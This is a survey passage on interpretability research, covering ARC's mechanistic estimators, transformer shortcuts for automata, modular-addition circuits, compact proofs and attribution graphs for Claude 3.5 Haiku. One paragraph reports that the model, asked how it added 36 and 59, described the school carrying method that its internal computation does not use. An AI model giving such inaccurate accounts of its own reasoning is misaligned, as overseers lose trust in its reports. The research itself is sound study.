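For circuits with an arbitrary structure, averages can be far harder to compute, even at depth two. A logical formula that is an AND of ORs is a two-level circuit, and its average output on random bits is the share of assignments that make it true. Counting these assignments exactly is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method would also show whether the count is zero, and would therefore solve every problem in NP. Valiant proved in 1979 that exact counting is #P-complete even if each OR has only two variables.

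The difficulty comes from the way clauses overlap. An OR of three variables is false for one eighth of all assignments. If the clauses were independent, a formula with m clauses would be true for a share of (7/8)ᵐ. Take the formula

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Assuming the clauses are independent gives an estimate of 10.7 satisfying assignments out of 16, and the actual number is 10. The estimate is much worse for a formula with eight clauses that all use the same three variables, one clause for each pattern of negations. Every assignment violates one of the clauses, so the formula is never true, but the same calculation predicts that it is true 34% of the time.

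Sampling still gives a rough estimate of the share of assignments that satisfy any formula, but it cannot reliably show whether that share is exactly zero. A formula with 100 variables may have only one satisfying assignment out of about 10³⁰, and a sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss it.

When the clauses are random, such overlaps are less likely, and estimators can exploit this. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimator that slightly outperforms sampling at estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula of this kind. Performance is measured by summing the squared errors over increasing computing budgets. For sampling, the squared errors shrink like 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so their sum grows without limit. The new estimator's sum is finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up.

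ARC had hoped that this was always possible. That conjecture was a stronger form of ARC's matching sampling principle, which holds that for any computation on random inputs, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the stronger conjecture, and ARC checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the conjecture is very likely false, but say the counterexample does not refute the original principle.

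That principle is hard to test because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the idea as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This excludes sampling a network's outputs or the behaviour of its parts. ARC had wanted to use strict outperformance as a formal substitute for a definition. Even without the counterexample, it would have been an imperfect substitute, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often meet the criterion too.

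### What changes when the weights are trained

Leaving out most of the higher cumulants is justified when the weights are random, but in a trained network a few of them could be essential. Suppose 20 units each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and any 19 of them are independent, but the product of all 20 is always +1. Every cumulant that links fewer than 20 of the units is zero, so an estimator that stops at the fourth order would treat them all as independent. If a later part of the network multiplies the 20 values, the estimator would predict an average of 0 when the output is always 1. Tracking every cumulant of order 20 is infeasible, because at width 256 there are about 10⁴⁸ entries.

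A hint that names the 20 units would solve the problem, because the estimator could then track that one cumulant. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes supplying such "advice" and updating it after each training step. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed an estimator that takes an explanation of the network as input, along with the weights and the permitted error.

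The advice could be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly be a random draw, in effect a compressed description of the weights. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, and gives the example of a model that begins by computing a one-way function of its weights. The useful structure might then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights could miss it.

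Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random networks that would make a good baseline for detecting structure. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, they prove that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. A ReLU averages 0.399, so it meets this condition only after that constant is subtracted. They propose wide random networks that meet the condition as a test case for another ARC conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a network has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random one, the property has a short explanation that a fast procedure can check.

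So far, experiments with changing weights have been small. Because their estimates are differentiable, Wu and colleagues could use them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that the algorithm's guarantees hold only for random weights. Another is that its errors are systematic and can accumulate from step to step, whereas sampling errors partly cancel.

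Adversarially chosen weights are harder still, since someone could build in the kind of dependence that the estimator ignores. Wu and colleagues think that handling both trained and adversarial networks will probably require information about how the weights were produced, such as the training history. Even for random weights, they don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones as the permitted error approaches zero.

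Real inputs are a separate obstacle because cumulant propagation starts from an exact description of the input distribution. For the text that people send to a chatbot, we have many examples but no such description. The ingredients Winer lists for ARC's plan include a way to handle such distributions and tools that detect structure as training adds it to the weights. He also mentions that outside academics could extend the work on MLPs to transformers.

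*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on estimating the probability of rare outputs from trained transformer language models with one to four layers. In the underlying paper, Wu and Hilton found that searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the distribution of the model's internal values. Both approaches did better than plain sampling.

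## What small trained networks show when they are taken apart

Complexity theory describes what a shallow network could compute, but training determines which of those computations a real network performs. Researchers therefore train small transformers on tasks with a known solution, then use the weights and internal values to work out how the network gets its answers. Because these networks have a small, known depth, the experiments help separate the effects of depth, width and training on how hard a network is to explain.

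### Shortcuts through a serial procedure

A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state by the same rule at every step. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied transformers that reproduce T such steps in a single pass. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

Without a limit on width, shortcuts would be easy to find. Ten layers could follow 100 moves by looking up ten at a time, but for the 60 rearrangements in A5 each layer would need a table with at least 60¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁷, rows. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts of moderate width, and prove that the following exist:

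| Automaton | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Any automaton with Q states | proportional to log T | attention proportional to Q, feed-forward to Q² |
| Solvable automaton with Q states | at most of order Q² log Q, for any T | more than exponential in Q; feed-forward also grows with T |
| Walk along a line of n cells with a wall at each end | 2 | attention proportional to n, feed-forward to T |

The first construction combines the steps in pairs, like the tree of additions. The second works for solvable automata, which are roughly those that contain no group like A5. It uses a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break the automaton down into counters and resettable memory cells, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks along similar lines. From easiest to hardest, its classes are memories whose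 entries can never be overwritten, memories that allow overwriting, solvable tasks, and unrestricted finite-state tracking. The depth in the second row doesn't depend on T, but the width bound is very large. If its unspecified constants were 1, it would be about 10¹⁰²⁴ feed-forward units for ten states.

The walker's position can be worked out from when the walker last stood at a wall and the number of moves in each direction since. A walker who was last at the left wall, in cell 1, and has since moved right three times and left once is in cell 3.

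Parity has an even shallower shortcut. For the string 101101, a serial machine flips its state at every 1 and goes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. A one-layer transformer can instead attend equally to all positions so far and get the number of ones: 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4. The feed-forward layer then has to distinguish odd counts from even ones. With ReLU units, it can do this for a count c by computing

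c − 2·max(0, c − 1) + 2·max(0, c − 2) − 2·max(0, c − 3)

which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for counts from 0 to 4. Every further count takes another unit, so the width grows with the length of the string. For a count of 5, this formula gives −1 instead of 1, because it has no unit for that case.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including those based on the group A5 and on all rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, and the more complex automata needed more layers.

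The learned shortcuts failed on sequences unlike those in training. The parity models were trained on strings that averaged half ones, and their accuracy fell as that share changed. Only about 16 in a million random 100-bit strings have more than 70 ones, so such counts almost never appear in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Recurrent networks had neither problem, and neither did transformers trained to write out each state and attend mainly to recent tokens.

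Limited depth and limited training data both contributed to these failures. A shallow network computes a count that the serial machine never needs, and training doesn't cover all of the count's possible values. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that located the walker's last visit to a wall, as in their construction, but could interpret only a few simple models.

### Two ways of tracking rearrangements

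Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how language models follow rearrangements of three or five objects. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and fine-tuned it to report the order of the objects after each of 100 rearrangements. They then compared its internal values with the patterns that four possible algorithms would produce.

One algorithm applies the rearrangements one at a time. Another, the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring groups. When the associative algorithm is given eight rearrangements, the last position holds the product of the last two after one layer, the last four after two layers and all eight after three. In the third layer, the last position needs only one other vector, the one at position 4, which holds the product of the first four.

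Li, Guo and Andreas used activation patching to find out which information a model still uses at each layer. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model, and replaced the vectors for the first few positions at one layer with those from the original sequence. If the answer moved back towards the original one, the model was still using those vectors. In the associative algorithm, the early stretch of text that no longer matters grows exponentially from layer to layer. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current order of the objects from the model's internal values.

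Some of the trained models matched the associative algorithm. The others first worked out the parity of the total number of swaps (whether it was odd or even), which rules out half the possible orders, and then used an associative procedure for the rest. In these models, some heads in early layers attended specifically to rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. Patching in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as the second algorithm predicts.

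The limit on depth does not explain why a model learned one algorithm rather than the other. For three objects, a constant-depth method needs only parity and counting modulo 3, but Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that used it for the whole task. Sometimes reordering the same training examples changed which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when they started from pretrained weights and the parity-based one when they started from random weights. If a model was first trained on parity, it then learned the parity-based algorithm.

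Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-based models. The latter often still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong.

Li, Guo and Andreas acknowledge that matching an algorithm's pattern is necessary but not sufficient for using that algorithm. The patterns rule out step-by-step tracking in these models, but the actual computation may be messier than either algorithm. The paper also leaves open whether language models use the same methods to follow a situation described in ordinary text.

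### Merging paths in a graph

Search also seems serial, because following a path means reaching one point before moving on to the next. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a graph, written as a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal. The model had to name the next point on a path to the goal. The main models had six layers, one attention head per layer, and a hidden size of 16, and the graphs had up to 41 points.

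The trained models searched from every point at once. Each point's vector stored a set of points reachable from it, and each layer could merge that set with the one stored for a point at its edge. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, as it does when a transformer follows k hops in about log₂ k layers.

Saparov and colleagues identified the algorithm by changing individual attention weights and input features and recording which changes affected later steps. They used the results to reconstruct a graph of the computation for each input. Path merging accounted for almost all the examples they analysed in the trained models, but not for those in an untrained one. The merges were often smaller than possible because the models had more layers than they needed. This helps explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps also handled searches of 13 and 14 steps, but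 no more.

The number of forward passes the method takes is proportional to the product of the number of layers, the square of the text length, the number of input features tested, and the number of inputs. A six-layer model with 128 tokens takes on the order of 100,000 passes per feature for a single input. By the same formula, Gemma 3 1B would take about 28 billion at its maximum text length.

Whether a model learned to search depended strongly on its training data. Simple random graphs rarely require a long search, and models trained on them did badly when one was necessary. Models trained on graphs with an even mix of search lengths, built so that simple heuristics would fail, got almost perfect results. But as the graphs got larger, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the models wider did not reliably help. Letting the model write out its search reduced the number of layers it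 needed, but the model still had difficulty learning on larger graphs.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected if the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its points, is at most 3ᴸ, or 27 for three layers. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the model towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs with larger diameters pushes it towards a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. In their experiments, ordinary transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the training data stayed within the limit.

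Performance also depends on the shape of the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. This may be because a few coordinates can describe positions on a grid, whereas separate chains have no such simple layout.

### Addition on a circle

The most thoroughly studied toy network adds two numbers modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used the prime 113 and a one-layer transformer with a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 feed-forward units. These dimensions imply about 226,000 parameters, many more than the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The network trained on 30% of the pairs and at first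 only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

The network adds numbers by adding angles. On a clock face with 12 hours, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The sum is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock, and 7 + 8 does leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. A network can do this with the sines and cosines of the two angles:

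cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 210° and 240°, these give 0 and 1, the coordinates of 90°. The output layer then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, so the right answer scores highest.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, too close for a reliable choice. The network therefore uses several circles, and the full set of numbers goes round each one a different number of times. Nanda and colleagues found five main frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

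Several findings support this account. The matrix that turns the 512 feed-forward values into scores acts almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the real scores with the formula's values slightly improved the network's predictions. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved performance.

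Networks that look almost the same can use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied versions with constant attention, which averages the two inputs. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the line between them. For 7 and 8 on the clock, the midpoint is close to the edge, in the direction of 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is again 3 o'clock. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. With a prime modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, but some are close to it, and the network has to rely on other frequencies for those pairs.

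### The feed-forward layer as an integral

Neither account explained how the feed-forward layer does its part of the calculation. Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling of angles by running every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for the second method, using a network with 512 feed-forward units that adds modulo 59.

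Researchers found that each unit works mainly with one frequency and has its own preferred angle φ. If the midpoint is at angle θ, the unit's response is proportional to max(0, cos(θ − φ)), so it is strongest when θ = φ. The unit contributes to the output in the direction 2φ. Eight units with preferred angles 45° apart can double angles fairly well. They turn 225° into exactly 90°, and 30° into 62.6° instead of 60°.

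Each unit contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, so with more units the sum approaches an integral over all angles, for which the doubling is exact. In the trained network, neighbouring units for one frequency are only about 3° apart. Yip and colleagues used this description to prove limits on the layer's error without running all 3,481 input pairs. Their method takes time proportional to the layer's number of parameters. They found the same structure in another 150 transformers. They also showed that the network uses secondary frequencies, twice the main ones, to compensate when two numbers are nearly opposite.

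Extra width makes this explanation more accurate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result, that a network whose weights are cosines with random phases adds two numbers correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows. The main obstacle for researchers was therefore finding the right coordinates for describing the weights, and then working out what the nonlinear units did in those coordinates, rather than the network's depth or width.

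Multiplication modulo a prime caused a similar problem. The weights of networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with a version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication and found a sparse pattern. The networks multiply by representing each number as a power of a fixed base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5.

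Fully explaining how a small network does modular addition took a lot of work. The explanation of the feed-forward layer came nearly two years after the paper by Nanda and colleagues, although the task's complete table of answers fits on a few pages. Some of that work carried over to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

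### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

An explanation of a network can sound right but leave out something important, so Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by turning them into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each proof uses a program that takes a network's weights and computes an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A proof is more compact when its program needs fewer operations.

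In one study, researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer, one attention head, 32 dimensions and no feed-forward layer, which makes about 8,300 parameters. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input is 20, 39, 40 and 41, the 41 therefore gets about 73% of the attention. Even in the difficult case of one 41 and three 40s, it gets about 53%.

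The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one relies on attention being a weighted average. If the network answers correctly whenever the input has at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be correct on mixtures of those inputs. The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Still shorter proofs use a worst-case bound for groups of smaller numbers instead of checking each one, or treat the attention score as if it depended only on the size of the number attended to.

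| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Worst cases for groups of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention scores as well | 4 million | 67.5% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. But the shortest proofs guarantee much less than the networks achieve. Some of the loss comes from considering parts of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes 0 in case A and 10 in case B, while another contributes within 1 of 10 in case A and within 1 of 0 in case B. Together they always contribute at least 9. Adding their separate minimums gives only −1, because the first part's minimum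 comes from case A and the second's from case B. Moving the second part's average for each case into the first part restores the bound of 9. Gross and colleagues used this method to raise the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The more serious problem is noise, meaning small deviations from the explanation that have no recognisable pattern. The main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as large as the next one, so treating it as the only pattern is nearly right. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices, and each matrix has small errors. If 32 random errors of size 0.1 add up, the total is typically about 0.6, but a proof must use the worst case of 3.2 unless the errors can be shown to partly cancel. The worst case is nearly 6 times the typical total, and over three such steps in a row that ratio could grow to about 180.

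When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the three matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. One possible response is to replace the guarantee with an estimate for typical noise, as the estimators for random networks do.

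Guarantees about these networks are difficult to prove because of what training leaves in the weights besides the main pattern. Depth cannot be the main cause, since each network has only one layer. In networks where the attention scores followed the main pattern more closely, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees.

Later studies have applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses it on networks that combine rearrangements of four or five objects, and argues that earlier explanations of such networks were incomplete. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for proofs based on crosscoders, which are auxiliary networks that describe a model's internal values as combinations of a few learned features. It reports that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees in this line of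 work.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a 32-parameter recurrent network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, but not a 432-parameter one that does the same task.

The smallest network in this series reads two numbers and has two hidden units and ten parameters. ARC found a version with simple weights that is always right. For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden values are (3, 0) after the first number. After the second, they are max(0, 5 − 3) and max(0, 3 − 5), or (2, 0). The scores for the two positions are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first. The trained version has nearly the same structure and makes about one error in 13,000. ARC derived this error rate from the weights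 with a few operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

That analysis checks every region of inputs in which the network behaves like a linear function. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network's depth includes its number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions to check and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

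The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its units approximately compute maximums, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one recent number left out. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC could not explain them in the same way. A hand-built network that extends the pattern has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate, but ARC could not match most of the trained units to it.

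ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling. Sampling is hard to match because the network takes so little computation to run. Running it on 10,000 random sequences takes about 58 million operations and gives an estimate of the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain:

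| Task | Parameters | What researchers have established |
|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of 2 numbers | 10 | A complete account, including the error rate |
| Second-largest of 3 numbers | 32 | A nearly complete account |
| Second-largest of 10 numbers | 432 | The approximate role of 5 of the 16 hidden units |
| Largest of 4 numbers | 8,300 | A short proof of 95.3% accuracy |
| Addition modulo 113 | 226,000 | A formula for 95% of the variance in the scores |

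These are different standards, so the rows are not a strict ranking. But the addition network is easier to describe than its size suggests because hundreds of its units follow the same pattern at different angles. The 432-parameter network has few units to compare, and most of them seem to combine several roles. It is also wider than the smaller related networks and takes more steps, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of width and depth.

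Researchers chose these tasks because each has a short, exact solution, which they knew before they looked at the weights. Nobody has such a solution for predicting text. Researchers could also generate inputs from a simple distribution and check every answer. The tasks require no store of unrelated facts, so they cannot show how much of a language model's weights such facts take up, or how much of the rest follows a pattern as regular as addition on a circle.

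## What large language models do inside one forward pass

Researchers studying a large language model have no known algorithm to look for in its weights. They can still trace how the model produced one output, remove layers to see what stops working, or test which questions it answers correctly when it can't write out intermediate steps.

### Replacing units with sparse features

Single feed-forward units in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers with units that are easier to label, which they call features.

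Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and stays at zero unless a weighted sum of the stream's numbers exceeds a threshold. An active feature contributes to the reconstructed output of that feed-forward layer and of every later one. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features, so only a few are active for each token. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token, and its average reconstruction error is 21.7%. A version for an 18-layer test model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active per token, and its error is 11.5%.

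These errors build up if the features replace the feed-forward layers without any correction. In the 18-layer model, the substitute then predicts the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, which exclude those where the original was wrong or very confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate substitute for each prompt. They add back what the features missed at each layer, and hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original pass. This version is built to give exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the features describe how the model works.

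With those values held constant, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and the added-back errors. An attribution graph shows the tokens, features and errors as nodes and their contributions as arrows.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains parallel paths. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

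Both paths have an intermediate step because no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature is active when a contribution from the first number plus one from the second exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 pair the same four contributions differently, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, although neither sum is 5. Even two-digit addition therefore has a minimum depth, because the model needs features for particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9, before it can group those that give the same sum.

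Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of selected features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for rough size disturbed the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path.

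When asked how it got 95, the model gave the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from learning to add. Its explanation is therefore not a reliable account of the forward pass.

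The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. This reuse shortens a description of the whole model, because one entry covers many contexts.

### The size and accuracy of attribution graphs

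Even for a short prompt, a complete graph can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues usually remove about 90% of the nodes, which lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 58% with 27 nodes, 70% with 55 nodes, and 87% with 236 nodes.

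The errors that the researchers add back also appear as nodes, and nobody can interpret them. Before pruning, one representative graph from the 18-layer model had a completeness score of 80%. By a stricter measure, which traces influence all the way from the prompt to the output, 39% of the influence came from error nodes.

The paths in these graphs are short. In one comparison on the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, in a model with 18 layers. Reading the graphs therefore takes work mostly because they have many nodes and arrows, and much less because the chains are long. But the method itself also shortens the paths, because one feature that writes to many layers can replace a whole chain. When each feature wrote to only one layer, the average was 3.7 steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", that version contained a path of seven features that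 all represented Copenhagen, while the standard version merged them into the first layer. If the original model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the standard version hides those steps.

Ameisen and colleagues also changed internal values in both the substitute and the original model and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. A graph may therefore describe single steps accurately but misrepresent the combined effect of several steps.

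Attention is a larger gap, because the graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends to one position over another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small", an important link between the features for opposites and those for "large" seems to depend on which position a head attends to, so the graph misses it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Once they have the features, they usually need an hour or two to work out the overall picture for a suitable prompt, plus time to check it. Their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind responses to relatively simple prompts.

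### Parallel paths and backup components

For almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues investigated, the model used several paths to the answer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas and combines them with features for capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirms that the intermediate step affects the answer. Their graph of the model's computation also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

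Researchers usually test whether a component matters by switching it off, but parallel paths can make this test misleading. If another path is enough to produce the answer, the output barely changes and the component looks unimportant. Some components also change their behaviour to compensate for the missing one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally contribute little to choosing a name in a sentence, but copy the name when the heads that usually do so are disabled.

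Finding such backups requires removing components in combination, and a model with only 1,000 components has about 166 million groups of three. Ameisen and colleagues also consider it too restrictive to look only for indispensable components, because mechanisms that work together can all be worth describing even if the model could do without any one of them.

### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

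A model with 80 layers doesn't necessarily carry out 80 steps that each depend on the previous one. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly using Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer open-weight model from Meta. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed school mathematics problems and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed.

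Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half affected the final prediction about as much but had little effect on the layers above it, so the later layers seem to make separate corrections to the same prediction. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier token positions had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.

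Another test used the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. These predictions became much more like the final one from about the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half mostly adjusts probabilities.

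The attribution graphs are consistent with this account. In many of them, the last position has important nodes in all layers, while earlier positions have them only in the lower layers. Lindsey and colleagues used a different model and method, so the agreement is useful evidence.

Contrary to their expectation, Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use their upper layers more on harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. With 20 examples for each level of difficulty, the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They also compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each layer of the larger model corresponded best to the layer at the same relative height in the smaller one,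 so the larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers.

### Evidence of several steps in one pass

A constant depth score doesn't show that models never combine intermediate results. The Texas experiment is one counterexample, and Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found longer chains in DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. One of their tasks consists of small systems of equations such as

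ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?

The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. The model had to answer without writing any steps. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at the answer position and averaged the results over 500 examples. The intermediate values appeared in lower layers and the answer in higher ones, as one would expect if each step uses the previous result.

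These findings don't directly contradict those of Csordás and colleagues, who studied older models and summarised the influence of whole layers. Such a summary could easily miss a few numbers passed from layer to layer. The logit lens, by contrast, can pick up a value in the residual stream that may play no part in the answer.

Whether a model succeeds can also depend on which layer performs each step. Brauer and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Biran and others on questions that combine two facts. The models identified the intermediate person or place in early layers and looked up the second fact in later ones. Copying a representation from a late layer back into an earlier one gave the models more layers to finish the computation and corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. A model with dozens of layers can therefore still have too few left after the first step to complete the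 second.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models answer two-step questions reliably when the second step resembles those in training and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts separately. It proposes running the same layers in a loop so that representations from different depths match. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether successive steps follow the order of the layers, so the account in which a model recalls one fact and then the next may not hold in general.

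### The cost of removing layers

Csordás and colleagues cite other researchers who removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although performance on mathematics suffered. In other experiments, skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers did little harm, except near the beginning and end of the model. Depth still has some value, because among 132 models on a public leaderboard the deeper ones generally performed better, even after adjusting for other measures of size.

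If half the layers of an 80-layer model were unnecessary for some task, removing them would halve both the serial depth and the work in the layers. Each remaining layer would be as wide as before and have as many parameters. For a model like Llama 3.1 70B, someone trying to explain the smaller model would still have about 35 billion parameters to account for.

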